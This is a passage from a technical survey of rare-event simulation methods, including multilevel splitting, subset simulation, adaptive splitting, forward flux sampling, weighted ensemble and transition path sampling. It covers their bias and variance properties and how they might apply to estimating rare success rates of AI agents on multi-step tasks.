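Garvels and colleagues study a different event in the same kind of system, an overflow of the second queue alone. When the first server is the bottleneck, this most likely happens because the first queue grows long and then empties into the second. The obvious score, the length of the second queue, stays near zero while the first queue grows. The system is small enough to calculate the committor numerically, and in eight of nine test cases, simulations that used it as the score reached a given accuracy between 30 and 700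 times as fast as those that used the obvious score. Garvels and colleagues also estimated the committor by simulating the queues backwards in time from the overflow. This worked less well, though still clearly better than the obvious score, but it requires a process whose reversed dynamics are known, so it can't be used for AI agents, which nobody can run backwards from a finished task.

*A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) shows that the levels have to fit the most likely path to the rare event, and that even with well-chosen levels, the method often falls short of the best achievable efficiency.

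### A poor score does not bias the estimate

All the scores above, good and bad, give the right answer on average. In Dean and Dupuis's version of splitting, the estimate is unbiased exactly when the copies made at a split have, on average, the same total weight as their parent. This condition does not involve the score, which determines which states get copied, and the weights correct for that.

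This is the main reason splitting is usable with an approximate score. But the guarantee assumes that the score and levels are fixed before the runs that use them.

Unbiasedness only guarantees that the estimates are right on average, so a single estimate can still look biased, which Garvels and colleagues call "apparent bias". With total length as the score and $n=30$, at least 39% of estimates made from 20,000 runs each are zero.

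### How far apart to place the levels

Once the score is fixed, the thresholds remain. Suppose that all arrivals at a level are equally good and that each of $m$ stages gets $n$ runs. As on the original walk, the squared relative error is then about

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{1-p_i}{p_i} = \frac1n\left(\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{1}{p_i} - m\right).$$

The product of the terms $1/p_i$ is fixed at $1/p$, and a sum of positive numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are all equal. So for a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when the stage probabilities are equal. In *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (1996), Glasserman and colleagues prove the corresponding result for fixed splitting with $1/p_i$ copies per arrival, where the work also depends on the levels.

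The best number of levels is a compromise. More levels make each stage easier, but each one needs its own $n$ runs. If every run costs the same, the total cost of reaching a given relative error is proportional to

$$m^2\,\frac{1-r}{r}, \qquad r = p^{1/m}.$$

L'Ecuyer and colleagues simplify this by dropping the factor $1-r$, and find the minimum at $m = -\tfrac12\ln p$, which makes each stage probability $e^{-2}\approx 0.135$. Keeping the factor moves the optimum to the solution of $r = e^{-2(1-r)}$, which is about 0.20. The difference hardly matters, as the figures for a one-in-a-million event show:

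| Stages | Probability of each stage | Total runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 100,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 89,100 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 32,400 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 30,400 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 29,500 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 31,100 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 39,800 |

Anything between 0.1 and 0.3 is within about 10% of the optimum. The first few levels bring nearly all of the gain.

Other ways of counting the work give other optimal probabilities. For RESTART, L'Ecuyer and colleagues report a recommendation of 1/2, with two copies at each level. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) studies a version that sets its levels as it runs and restarts only the trajectories that have made the least progress. This version works best when it restarts one trajectory at a time, which gives each stage a probability of 0.999 if there are a thousand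 trajectories. The many stages add little work because each needs only one new run.

### One hard step

Suppose an agent's task has five milestones. It passes four of them half the time each and the fifth once in 10,000 attempts, so its overall success rate is $0.5^4\times10^{-4} = 6.25\times10^{-6}$. We assume for now that the chance of passing each milestone doesn't depend on how the agent reached it.

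With $n$ runs per milestone, each easy milestone adds $1/n$ to the squared relative error and the hard one adds $9{,}999/n$, which is 99.96% of the total. A relative error of 10% requires about a million runs per milestone, or five million in all. If the same task were divided into five equally difficult stages, each would have a probability of about 0.091 and add about $10/n$. The same relative error would then require about 5,000 runs per stage, 200 times fewer than before.

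Giving the easy milestones fewer runs reduces the total from five million to 1.1 million under the best allocation. Direct sampling needs 16 million complete runs, so milestones around the hard step reduce the number by a factor of at most about 15, which is about the same reduction as skipping the four easy steps. Adding more milestones among the easy steps would barely reduce the total further. Dividing the hard step into four parts with a probability of 0.1 each would bring the total down to 32,000 runs.

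Whether the hard step can be divided depends on the task. A random guess at a four-digit code succeeds with probability $10^{-4}$. If the lock confirms each correct digit, the guess can be divided into four stages, each with probability 0.1. If the lock reacts only to the complete code, no state along the way has a better chance than any other, so the committor jumps from $10^{-4}$ to 1 and no progress score can help. An agent that has to hit on one unlikely idea may be in the same position, but an agent that has to find a flaw by narrowing down its location probably isn't.

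### Scores for agents

For an agent, the committor is the chance of finishing the task from the current state, which includes the agent's files, the conversation so far and the remaining budget. An evaluator can estimate it for one state by restarting the agent there many times, as researchers have done at points along coding runs, but doing this at every step takes too much compute.

The simplest substitute is a count of completed milestones. It is easy to compute and check, but like total queue length, it values easy and hard steps alike. Suppose the agent can complete the five milestones above in any order. A run that has done the four easy ones scores 4 and has a $10^{-4}$ chance of finishing. A run that has done only the hard one scores 1, but its chance is 0.0625, or 625 times higher. Weighting each milestone by $-\ln p_i$, as with the queues, corrects the order by giving the four easy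 milestones a total of 2.8 and the hard one 9.2. Rough guesses of the probabilities are enough to set the weights. A count also has to allow for runs that finish the task without passing a milestone, for example by defining each level as "this score or task complete", or the estimate will miss those routes.

Evaluators could also ask another language model to judge how far a run has come. Its ratings don't have to be accurate probabilities, because only their order matters. The judge also doesn't need to see the full state of the run. In one of Dean and Dupuis's examples, the arrival and service rates switch at random between two regimes, and a score that ignores the regime still works very well, although each copy must preserve the regime. However, *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) objects that judges of this kind inherit the cost and failure modes of the system they are meant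 to analyse. If a judge doesn't recognise an unusual attack as promising, it will rank the attack low, and splitting will make few copies of it.

Gill and colleagues train a predictor instead. A text encoder turns each of the agent's actions and each response from the environment into a list of numbers, and a small neural network condenses the whole run into a single point. For a new task, the predictor needs a few successful runs and a few failed ones. It scores any other run by whether its point lies closer to the average success or to the average failure. The predictor's quality is measured by AUROC, the probability that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. With about 33 labelled runs of each task, AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 on new tasks from three benchmarks (customer service, calling software functions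 and medical diagnosis).

Those figures are for complete runs, but splitting needs a score during the run. A second version of the predictor predicts the outcome of unfinished runs and can abstain. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it made an early prediction for 45% of the customer-service runs, and 84% of those predictions were correct. For function calls, it made an early prediction for 37% of runs, and 90% were correct. On medical diagnosis it did little better than chance. The predictor transferred fairly well to agents built on other models, but on a benchmark it had not been trained on, it did no better than an untrained network.

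Task selection is the larger obstacle for rare successes. Gill and colleagues ran each task ten times and discarded it if all ten runs had the same outcome, because learning to distinguish success from failure requires examples of both. They then made 50 runs per task and trained only on tasks with at least eight successes and eight failures, or success rates of roughly 16% to 84%. A task with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of being discarded in the first screening. At a success rate of one in a million, collecting eight successes would take eight million runs on average. Yang and colleagues likewise note that training any learned score on a rare event is itself a rare-event problem.

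A predictor trained on common successes may still rank runs usefully on a harder task of the same kind, but the published results do not test this. For splitting, it would have to distinguish a run with a success probability of $10^{-3}$ from one with $10^{-5}$, and both will almost certainly be labelled as failures. Because successes are scarce, the predictor could instead be trained to predict whether a run reaches the next level. At a stage probability of 0.1, about 80 runs would give eight arrivals on average. Like total queue length, however, such a score can favour runs that reach the next level and then get stuck.

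How the evaluator uses the prediction matters more than how accurate it is. Gill and colleagues built their predictor to save computation during training. It stops a run once its confidence is high enough and records the predicted outcome as the result. This would make an estimate of a tiny success rate useless, because if the predictor misclassifies one failing run in a hundred as a success, the estimated rate is about 1% even if the true rate is one in a million. If the evaluator uses the same predictor only to decide which runs to copy, its errors can waste computation but don't change the average of the estimates.

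## Subset simulation and adaptive levels in structural reliability

Multilevel splitting is unbiased if the levels are fixed before the runs that use them, but structural engineers rarely know where to put them. To estimate how likely an earthquake is to bend a building beyond a limit, they would first need to know what smaller deformation is exceeded in one earthquake in ten, in one in a hundred, and so on. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck avoided this by setting each level from the results of the simulation so far. They introduced their method, subset simulation, in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) and tested it there on an oscillator driven by random noise and a five-storey building under random ground motion. Two years later they applied it to earthquake risk in *Subset Simulation and its Application to Seismic Risk Based on Dynamic Analysis*.

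### A random input instead of a random process

*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) describes how engineers simulate a building's response to an artificial earthquake. A computer draws a long list of independent normal random numbers, filters them to give the shaking a realistic mix of frequencies, and multiplies the result by a curve that makes the shaking build up and die away. A structural model then calculates the building's response. All the randomness is in the list, so the same list always produces the same response. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) notes that lists of about a thousand numbers are not unusual and that each response is slow to calculate, so the total computing time depends on how many lists the engineer tries.

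Let $u$ be the list, $p(u)$ its probability density and $g(u)$ the resulting deformation. The rare event is $g(u) > b$. The list can also include uncertain properties of the building, such as its stiffness.

Subset simulation turns a few lists of inputs that exceed a level into many by altering the numbers in the lists. It has to do this because all the inputs in a complete list have already been drawn, so the list can't be copied and continued with new random steps the way a random walk that reaches level 10 can.

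### The algorithm on a case with a known answer

Beck and Zuev note that no exact formula exists for the probability that even a single oscillator exceeds its limit at some point during the shaking. At a fixed moment, however, the displacement of a linear building is a weighted sum of the normal inputs, so it is normally distributed and exceeds 4.75 standard deviations with probability $10^{-6}$.

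Subset simulation begins with direct sampling. It draws 2,000 lists, calculates the response to each and sorts them by response. It puts the first threshold halfway between the 200th and 201st largest responses, so that a fraction $p_0 = 0.1$ of the lists exceeds it. In this example the threshold lands near 1.28 standard deviations. The 200 lists above it become seeds, and a Markov chain generates nine more lists from each seed, all above the same threshold. This brings the population back to 2,000. Sorting the new population gives a second threshold near 2.33, and the next three fall near 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26. The algorithm stops when at least a tenth of the population exceeds the real limit. If there were $L$ stages and $n_b$ of the last $n$ lists exceed the limit, the estimate is

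$$\hat p = p_0^{\,L-1}\,\frac{n_b}{n}.$$

### The Markov chain step

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which each new state depends only on the current one. In subset simulation, a state is a complete list of inputs. The target distribution is the original distribution restricted to lists above the threshold. The chain must preserve this distribution, meaning that if the current list follows it, the next one must too.

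The Metropolis algorithm achieves this with a simple rule. From the current list $u$, propose a new list $v$ by adding random changes, drawn so that a proposal from $u$ to $v$ is as likely as one from $v$ to $u$. Accept $v$ with probability

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{p(v)}{p(u)}\right),$$

and otherwise keep $u$ and count it again. The probability of being at $u$ and moving to $v$ is then proportional to $p(u)\min(1,p(v)/p(u))$, which equals $\min(p(u),p(v))$. Swapping $u$ and $v$ leaves this expression unchanged, so equal amounts of probability flow in both directions and the distribution stays as it is. To remain above the threshold, the algorithm also rejects any $v$ whose response is too small. This does not affect the balance between two lists that are both above it.

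The plain rule fails with a thousand inputs. If the proposal adds a standard normal change to each of a thousand standard normal numbers, $p(v)/p(u)$ is typically around $e^{-500}$, and the chain almost never moves. The rule accepts much smaller changes, but then successive lists are almost identical. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) attributes the original algorithm's failure in high dimensions to this strong correlation. Au and Beck therefore accept or reject the change to each number separately, which is valid because the numbers are independent. About 70% of the numbers then change at each step. One run of the structural model shows whether the resulting list is still above the threshold.

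Small changes produce near copies of the old list, and large ones often produce candidates that fall below the threshold, so the chain repeats the old list. Beck and Zuev suggest choosing the size of the changes so that the chain accepts between 30% and 50% of candidates. The chain needs no warm-up period because its seeds already follow the target distribution.

Beck and Zuev also describe a version closer to ordinary splitting, which keeps each successful list up to the moment the response first crosses the threshold and redraws the rest. This saves recalculating the first part of the motion and guarantees that every new list exceeds the threshold. But the building's stiffness applies from the start, so all the lists made from one seed must share it, whereas the Markov chain can vary the stiffness as well.

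### How correlation increases the error

With $n$ independent samples, the squared relative error of one stage is $(1-p_0)/(np_0)$, as in coin tossing. Samples from the same chain resemble each other, so they carry less information. Suppose each chain contributes $m$ samples, and let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two samples $k$ steps apart, where the outcome is whether a sample exceeds the next threshold. A chain contains $m-k$ such pairs. Adding up their covariances multiplies the variance by $1+\gamma$, where

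$$\gamma = 2\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{m}\Big)\rho_k .$$

For chains of ten, $\gamma$ is 0 if the samples are independent and 9 if the samples within each chain are identical, in which case 2,000 samples are only as informative as their 200 seeds. Beck and Zuev report that $\gamma$ is about 3 with well-chosen proposals, which makes 2,000 samples as informative as 500 independent ones.

For the whole procedure with $N$ samples in total, they give the squared relative error as

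$$\delta^2 = \frac{(1+\gamma)(1-p_0)}{N p_0}\left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln p_0}\right)^{r}, \qquad 2\le r\le 3 .$$

The fraction in brackets is the number of stages, six in the example. If the errors of different stages are independent, $r=2$, because the variances of the stages add up and the stages share the $N$ samples. If the errors all go in the same direction, $r=3$. Numerical experiments support $r=2$. With that value, the example's six stages of 2,000 samples give a relative error of 33%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 130,000 samples, four times as many as six stages of independent runs would need.

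Beck and Zuev try the methods on the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, with random noise added. The rare event is an escape from a region that the system would never leave without the noise. With 10,000 samples, direct sampling found no escapes in simulations shorter than 15 seconds. The splitting version of subset simulation, with 2,000 samples per level, also returned zero for simulations shorter than 12 seconds, probably because trajectories that cross a threshold just before the end leave almost nothing to redraw.

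Subset simulation treats the structural model as a black box, so it is less efficient than methods that exploit known properties of the model. For linear structures with normal inputs, Beck and Zuev cite a form of importance sampling whose relative error from $N$ samples is about $1/\sqrt N$ however rare the event is, so 100 samples are enough for a relative error of about 10%.

When the model is a black box, subset simulation may also sample in the wrong direction. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) warns that this can happen if the regions above the early thresholds do not gradually take the shape of the final failure region. Suppose one kind of shaking easily produces moderate deformations but can never reach the failure limit, while a rarer kind can. The early stages fill the population with samples of the first kind and may lose the second altogether.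 Splitting on total queue length has the same problem.

### Why thresholds taken from the data cause a bias

The algorithm counts the probability of passing the first threshold as exactly 0.1. The true probability $V$ of exceeding that threshold varies from one repetition to the next, because the threshold depends on the samples. Suppose, to keep the calculation simple, that all later samples are independent draws from the right distribution. The later stages then estimate $p/V$ on average, so the final estimate averages $p\,E[0.1/V]$. That is correct only if $E[0.1/V]=1$. For a threshold halfway between the $k$-th and the next largest of $n$ responses, the theory of ordered samples gives

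$$E\!\left[\frac{k/n}{V}\right] \approx 1+\frac{1}{2k}.$$

With $k=200$, each threshold makes the estimate 0.25% too high on average, so five make it about 1.2% too high. Since $k = p_0n$, the bias shrinks as $1/n$, while the random error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* therefore calls the bias negligible next to the random error, which is 33% in the example.

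Both that paper and *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) also attribute part of the bias to correlation. If the thresholds were fixed in advance, correlation would affect only the variance. The proof for the random walk would still work, because the Markov chain preserves the distribution above each threshold. But when the samples set the threshold, the lists generated next resemble the lists that determined it, and the simple calculation above doesn't account for all of the bias.

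The bias in that calculation disappears if the threshold is set at the best response among the discarded lists instead of midway between that response and the worst surviving one. $E[(k/n)/V]$ is then exactly 1.

### Removing the worst trajectory each time

Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Cérou and Guyader proposed in 2007, sets its thresholds in this way. In its simplest form it runs $n$ trajectories to their end and records the highest score that each one reached. It removes the trajectory with the lowest maximum and picks one of the others at random. It copies that one up to the moment when it first exceeded the removed trajectory's maximum, and continues the copy with fresh randomness. It repeats this until all $n$ trajectories have reached the rare event. Each round keeps a fraction $1-1/n$ of the trajectories, so after $K$ rounds the estimate is

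$$\hat p = \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{K}.$$

The variance has a simple form in the ideal case, where the score is continuous and all states with the same score have the same chance of success. For each trajectory, let $S$ be minus the logarithm of the probability that a new trajectory would get at least as far. Then $S$ exceeds any value $s$ with probability $e^{-s}$, so it has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a trajectory succeeds if $S > -\ln p$. The exponential distribution has no memory: given that a replacement gets past the removed trajectory, the extra distance is again exponential with mean 1. The lowest of $n$ such values therefore advances by $1/n$ on average in each round, and the number of rounds $K$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $-n\ln p$. It follows that

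$$E[\hat p] = p, \qquad \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = p^{-1/n}-1 \approx \frac{-\ln p}{n}.$$

With a thousand trajectories and $p=10^{-6}$, the algorithm takes 13,800 rounds on average and has a relative error of 11.8%. The table compares the computation needed to reach a relative error of 10%.

| Method | Runs for a 10% relative error, $p=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 100,000,000 |
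| Subset simulation, $p_0=0.1$, $\gamma=3$ | 130,000 |
| Splitting with six equal fixed levels | 32,400 |
| Adaptive splitting, one removal per round | 20,600 |

Both splitting figures assume that all trajectories that reach a level are equally likely to reach the next one. Most of the runs in the last row are also partial, since each replacement starts from a point that another trajectory has already reached.

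### When adaptive splitting is exactly unbiased

An imperfect score increases the variance, but the estimate can remain exactly unbiased. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that it is unbiased for any score and any number of trajectories, provided that the process moves in steps and the next state depends only on the current one. Their theorem covers trajectories that can be continued from an intermediate state with fresh randomness, but not Metropolis chains on complete input lists.

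One condition is that the algorithm must decide whether the threshold lies at or below a score $z$ using only what each trajectory did until it first exceeded $z$. A threshold set at the maximum score of a discarded trajectory satisfies this condition. The midpoint rule of subset simulation violates it, because the midpoint depends on how far a surviving sample exceeded the threshold.

If several trajectories share the lowest maximum, the algorithm must remove all of them and copy only trajectories with a strictly higher maximum. If it removes $K_i$ trajectories in round $i$, that round contributes a factor $(n-K_i)/n$. The estimate is the product of these factors and the fraction of trajectories that have reached the event when the algorithm stops. If all $n$ trajectories tie below the target, none is left to copy and the estimate is zero.

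On the random walk from 1 to 20, ties are common. Of 1,000 walks, about 600 step straight down to 0, so they share a maximum of 1. Removing them together gives a factor of 0.4, which is the true probability of reaching 2. A program that removes them one at a time, multiplying by 0.999 for each, gets 0.55. The error recurs at every position, so the final estimate is about six times too high, no matter how many walks the program uses.

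Ties also occur with continuous scores. Bréhier and colleagues describe how a copy can start at its parent's highest point and then only fall, so that parent and copy have the same maximum. This is unlikely in any one round but does happen over many rounds.

Because the average doesn't depend on the score, they recommend repeating the estimate with different scores and comparing the results. If the confidence intervals don't overlap, as happened with some in their experiments, the estimates appear biased and more repetitions are needed.

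### Fixed milestones and no Markov chain for agents

Adaptive levels help little when an evaluator scores an agent by completed milestones. The task determines the milestones, and five milestones allow only six possible scores. Nearly all runs tie with others, so adaptive splitting that handles ties correctly is effectively the same as splitting with fixed levels. It also cannot place a new level within a hard step. A finer score, such as a predictor's rating of each partial run, would make adaptive levels more useful by distinguishing between runs that have completed the same milestones.

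Agent evaluations also lack the other main step of subset simulation, which turns one successful run into a different successful run while preserving the distribution of such runs. An evaluator could rewrite a successful transcript or write a similar starting point, but neither method has an acceptance rule that preserves this distribution. For single outputs of small language models, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, run a chain of such steps on the models' internal activations, but the chain preserves a fitted distribution rather than the true one.

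In principle, subset simulation could treat an agent's run like the building's response. If the environment is deterministic, the run depends only on the random numbers that select each token, and their distribution is known. A Metropolis step could change a few of these numbers, rerun the agent and keep the new run if it still passes the milestone. A small change in the ground motion usually changes a building's response only slightly, but one different token early in a run can change every later action. The new run is then close to a fresh attempt and passes the milestone about as rarely as any other, so the chain mostly repeats the run it started with.

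## Three methods from molecular simulation

A genetic switch or a protein can stay in one state for a long time and then cross to another almost instantly. Bacteriophage lambda, a virus that can lie dormant inside a bacterium, has a switch that flips by itself less than once in a billion bacterial generations. A simulation has to work through the whole wait in small steps. *Reducing Weighted Ensemble Variance With Optimal Trajectory Management* (Ryu, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gives the length of one step in a molecular simulation as a few femtoseconds. Simulating one microsecond therefore takes hundreds of millions of steps, and many proteins need longer than that to fold.

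Chemists summarise such a process by its rate $k$, the average number of crossings per unit of time spent in the first state. If the chance of crossing doesn't depend on how long the system has waited, the average wait is $1/k$, and the probability of a crossing within a short time $t$ is about $kt$. A reaction coordinate is a variable that tracks the progress of a crossing. It serves the same purpose as the importance function in splitting and is just as hard to choose.

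### Forward flux sampling on a genetic switch

Allen, Warren and ten Wolde introduced forward flux sampling in *Sampling rare switching events in biochemical networks* (2005). Their test case is a simplified model of the switch in bacteriophage lambda. Two genes, A and B, each produce a protein. Two copies of the same protein can form a pair, and a pair that attaches to the DNA turns off the other protein's gene. The switch therefore has two stable states, one with many A proteins and one with many B proteins, and flips only when chance fluctuations favour the scarcer protein. The progress score is the number of B proteins minus the number of A proteins. The simulation starts with far more A proteins than B proteins, and the switch counts as flipped when the score reaches 25.

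The first stage is an ordinary simulation of the A state. Whenever the score rises above −25, the program adds one to a counter and stores the complete state, which consists of the number of each kind of molecule and whatever is attached to the DNA. Dividing the count by the simulated time gives the flux $\Phi$ through the first surface. From the stored states, the program continues with fixed-effort splitting. The further surfaces serve as levels, and a run fails if it returns to the A state. The rate is

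$$k = \Phi\; P(\lambda_2\mid\lambda_1)\,P(\lambda_3\mid\lambda_2)\cdots P(\lambda_B\mid\lambda_n),$$

where $P(\lambda_{i+1}\mid\lambda_i)$ is the probability that a system arriving at surface $i$ from the A state reaches surface $i+1$ before it returns to A.

Allen and colleagues used 11 surfaces, with 10,000 stored states and 100,000 runs at each. Their unit of time was the average time an active gene takes to make one protein. The flux was 0.0121 crossings per unit of time. The product of the crossing probabilities was $7.8\times10^{-5}$, so about one crossing in 13,000 led to a flip. The rate was therefore $9.4\times10^{-7}$, or one flip in about a million units of time. Direct simulations long enough to contain 8,808 flips gave the same rate but took 40 to 90 times as much computation. For a more stable switch, which flips 500 times less often, they calculated a rate that direct simulation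 could hardly have measured.

Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde (2009) acknowledge in *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* that the method's inventors learned only later that telecommunications engineers already had a similar method, RESTART. Like splitting, the method requires that every path cross every surface in turn and that runs from the same stored state be able to diverge. The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant over time.

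Many older methods for simulating molecules work only at equilibrium, where every process is as frequent as its reverse and a known formula gives the long-run probability of each state. The genetic switch is not at equilibrium. Genes make proteins and the cell breaks them down, but no reaction reverses protein production, so the paths from A to B are not the paths from B to A run backwards, even though the two halves of the model are mirror images. A method that started its runs from the long-run mix of states at a surface would include systems on their way back from B. Forward flux sampling starts only from states that the simulation reached from A and never simulates backwards in time, so it doesn't need a formula for the long-run distribution. This also makes it easy to use in other fields. *Studying Rare Events using Forward-Flux Sampling* (2019) describes applications to magnetic domains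 as well as biochemical networks.

The method depends heavily on the states stored at the first surface. If 1% of first crossings have some favourable property and succeed one time in ten, while the other 99% succeed one time in 100,000, the average probability of success is about 0.001. With 50 stored states, there is a 61% chance that none has the property. The estimate is then 0.00001, a hundred times too low, however many runs start from those 50 states. If at least one state has the property, the estimate is 0.002 or more. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but most repetitions give a far lower number, even though every later stage may show plenty of successful runs.

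The 2009 review by Allen and colleagues describes a model of crystal formation in which one variable changes much more slowly than the other. When the progress score used only the fast variable, the simulation did not explore the slow one and gave a wrong rate. A study of a protein with several folding routes also got a wrong rate, perhaps because it collected too few first crossings. The number of stored states can be misleading, because a thousand crossings recorded in quick succession may all have nearly the same value of a slow variable.

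### Weighted ensemble

Huber and Kim published the weighted ensemble method in 1996 to simulate a small molecule finding its binding site on a protein. The method follows many trajectories at once and gives each a weight, with the weights summing to one. The user divides the possible states into regions called bins, and at fixed intervals the program checks which bin each trajectory is in. If a bin has too few trajectories, the program splits some of them into copies and divides the weight among the copies. If a bin has too many, it merges pairs. *Markov State Models with Weighted Ensemble Simulation* describes how to merge two trajectories with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. The program keeps A with probability $w_A/(w_A+w_B)$ and B otherwise, deletes the other trajectory, and gives the survivor the combined weight without changing its path.

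The table shows a small example with two trajectories per occupied bin. Both start in bin 1 with weight 1/2. By the first check, one has moved to bin 2.

| Check | Weights on arrival | Weights after splitting and merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bin 1: 1/2. Bin 2: 1/2 | Bin 1: 1/4, 1/4. Bin 2: 1/4, 1/4 |
| 2 | Bin 1: 1/4, 1/4, 1/4. Bin 4: 1/4 | Bin 1: 1/2, 1/4. Bin 4: 1/8, 1/8 |
| 3 | Bin 1: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. Bin 4: 1/8 | Bin 1: 1/2, 3/8. Bin 4: 1/16, 1/16 |

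Before the second check, one of the trajectories in bin 2 jumps to bin 4 and the other falls back to bin 1. Bin 1 now has three trajectories, so the program merges two of them. Before the third check, one of the two trajectories in bin 4 also falls back to bin 1. The program merges the two lightest trajectories in bin 1, keeping the one with weight 1/4 two times out of three. The weights in each row add up to one.

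The proof that this causes no bias takes only a few lines. Let $q_i$ be the probability that trajectory $i$, continued without further splitting or merging, reaches the target by some fixed time. The total weight that should arrive is $\sum_i w_iq_i$. Splitting doesn't change this sum, because the copies share their parent's weight. Merging A and B leaves, on average,

$$\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B}(w_A+w_B)\,q_A+\frac{w_B}{w_A+w_B}(w_A+w_B)\,q_B = w_Aq_A+w_Bq_B .$$

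Between checks, the trajectories follow the original process, which also keeps the sum the same on average. The total weight that reaches the target by the fixed time is therefore an unbiased estimate of the probability of reaching it, for any number of trajectories.

The proof does not involve the bins, which only determine which trajectories to split and merge. A trajectory can therefore skip bins, visit them in any order or go back, and the bins can change during the simulation. Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman (2008), in *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact*, checked this by choosing the number of bins at random before every round of splitting and merging, and got the same results as with fixed bins. They also showed that the process may depend on its entire past, provided that each copy inherits that past. They tested this with a walk on a grid that is more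 likely to move to the squares it has visited least often. The weighted ensemble estimated that 10.865% of walks reached the far wall before the near one, with an error of 0.015 percentage points, and direct simulation gave 10.854%.

To estimate a rate, chemists usually return each trajectory that reaches the target to the starting state, with its weight unchanged. The weight arriving per unit of time eventually levels off, and the average crossing time is one divided by that steady value. Estimates made before then can be inaccurate, so chemists discard the early part of the simulation.

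### Bad bins and disagreement between runs

The choice of bins strongly affects how much the results vary between runs. *Weighted ensemble* (Aristoff, Copperman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of choosing bins for a particle moving in a two-dimensional landscape, where the flow into the target was about one in a million. Bins based on straight-line distance to the target did worse than direct sampling, regardless of how many were used. With 40 bins based on the expected time to reach the target, the variance was more than 100 times lower than with direct sampling.

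For a long-run rate, then, the ideal score is the expected time to the target, whereas for a single attempt it is the committor. The two can differ when a path has to cross several barriers. Aristoff and colleagues also calculate how much the method can gain at best. If $v(x)^2$ measures how much uncertainty one interval starting from state $x$ adds to the estimate, direct sampling has at most

$$\frac{\text{average of } v^2}{(\text{average of } v)^2}$$

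times the variance of the weighted ensemble, where the averages run over the states in which the process spends its time. The ratio is large if nearly all the uncertainty comes from a few rarely visited states. It is 1 if every state contributes equally, as with the lock that reacts only to the complete code.

Ryu and colleagues repeatedly simulated the folding of the small protein NTL9 in a solvent about as viscous as water, with bins based on how closely the protein resembled its folded shape. Six of 20 runs produced no folding. The estimates from the other 14 spanned 35 orders of magnitude, so wide a range that their average is practically the largest estimate divided by the number of runs. Ryu and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to some of these runs, used it to estimate the expected folding time from each state, and drew new bins from those estimates. All ten runs with the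 new bins produced folding, and their estimates spanned 12 orders of magnitude, which is a large improvement but still leaves the rate very uncertain. In a less viscous solvent, four of five runs produced folding with the original bins, compared with three of five and two of five with two sets of new bins.

Someone who had made only one of the first 20 runs could have reported a rate wrong by many orders of magnitude, with no sign of the error in the output. Repeating the whole procedure reveals disagreement between runs, but it doesn't help if every run misses the same route. Ryu and colleagues note that the usual checks on their statistical model can't detect a missed route, and they know of no analysis that can.

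### Transition path sampling

Dellago, Bolhuis and Chandler developed transition path sampling in the late 1990s for cases where nobody knows a good reaction coordinate. It starts from one complete, successful path and repeatedly changes it to produce others. *Dynamical Rare event simulation techniques for equilibrium and non-equilibrium systems* (2011) describes this as a random walk in the space of paths.

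The usual change is a shooting move. The program picks a random moment on the current path, slightly alters the velocities of the atoms, and runs the simulation forwards and backwards in time from there. If the new path doesn't connect the two states, the program rejects it and counts the old one again. If it does, the program applies the Metropolis rule that subset simulation uses for lists of inputs. A path with states $x_0,\dots,x_L$ has probability

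$$P[x] = \rho(x_0)\prod_{i=0}^{L-1} p(x_i\to x_{i+1}),$$

where $\rho(x_0)$ is the probability of the starting state. Let $g(x\to y)$ be the probability that a shooting move turns path $x$ into path $y$. The program accepts $y$ with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{P[y]\;g(y\to x)}{P[x]\;g(x\to y)}\right).$$

A simpler move for a random process keeps the path up to the chosen moment and continues from there with fresh randomness. The probabilities of the new steps appear in both $P[y]$ and $g(x\to y)$ and cancel, as do those of the old steps. If the program picks the moment uniformly, only the path lengths remain, and the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and the old length divided by the new length. Leaving out this factor would make long paths too common in the sample. Such mistakes can go unnoticed for years. In *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition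 Path Sampling*, Falkner, Coretti and colleagues (2024) found that two published methods needed corrected acceptance rules.

As in subset simulation, the changes should be neither too small nor too large, and *Precision shooting* (2008) recommends accepting roughly 40% of the moves. On long crossings, it may be impossible to make the change small enough, because molecular trajectories that start almost together soon separate. If the change is smaller than about $10^{-15}$, the computer rounds it away and the new path retraces the old one. *An Always-Accepting Algorithm for Transition Path Sampling* (2026) avoids failed shots by building new paths that always connect the two states, but it too needs an existing path to start from.

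In the long run, the method produces successful paths in the right proportions, so it shows how successes happen, for example which part of a protein folds first. The sampled paths can't be used to estimate how often successes happen, because the probability of a path among successful paths is $P[x]$ divided by the total probability of success, and this total cancels in the acceptance rule. Estimating the rate takes more stages. Transition interface sampling, a later variant, uses shooting to collect paths that reach one surface, counts the fraction that reach the next, and multiplies the fractions, which again requires a progress score.

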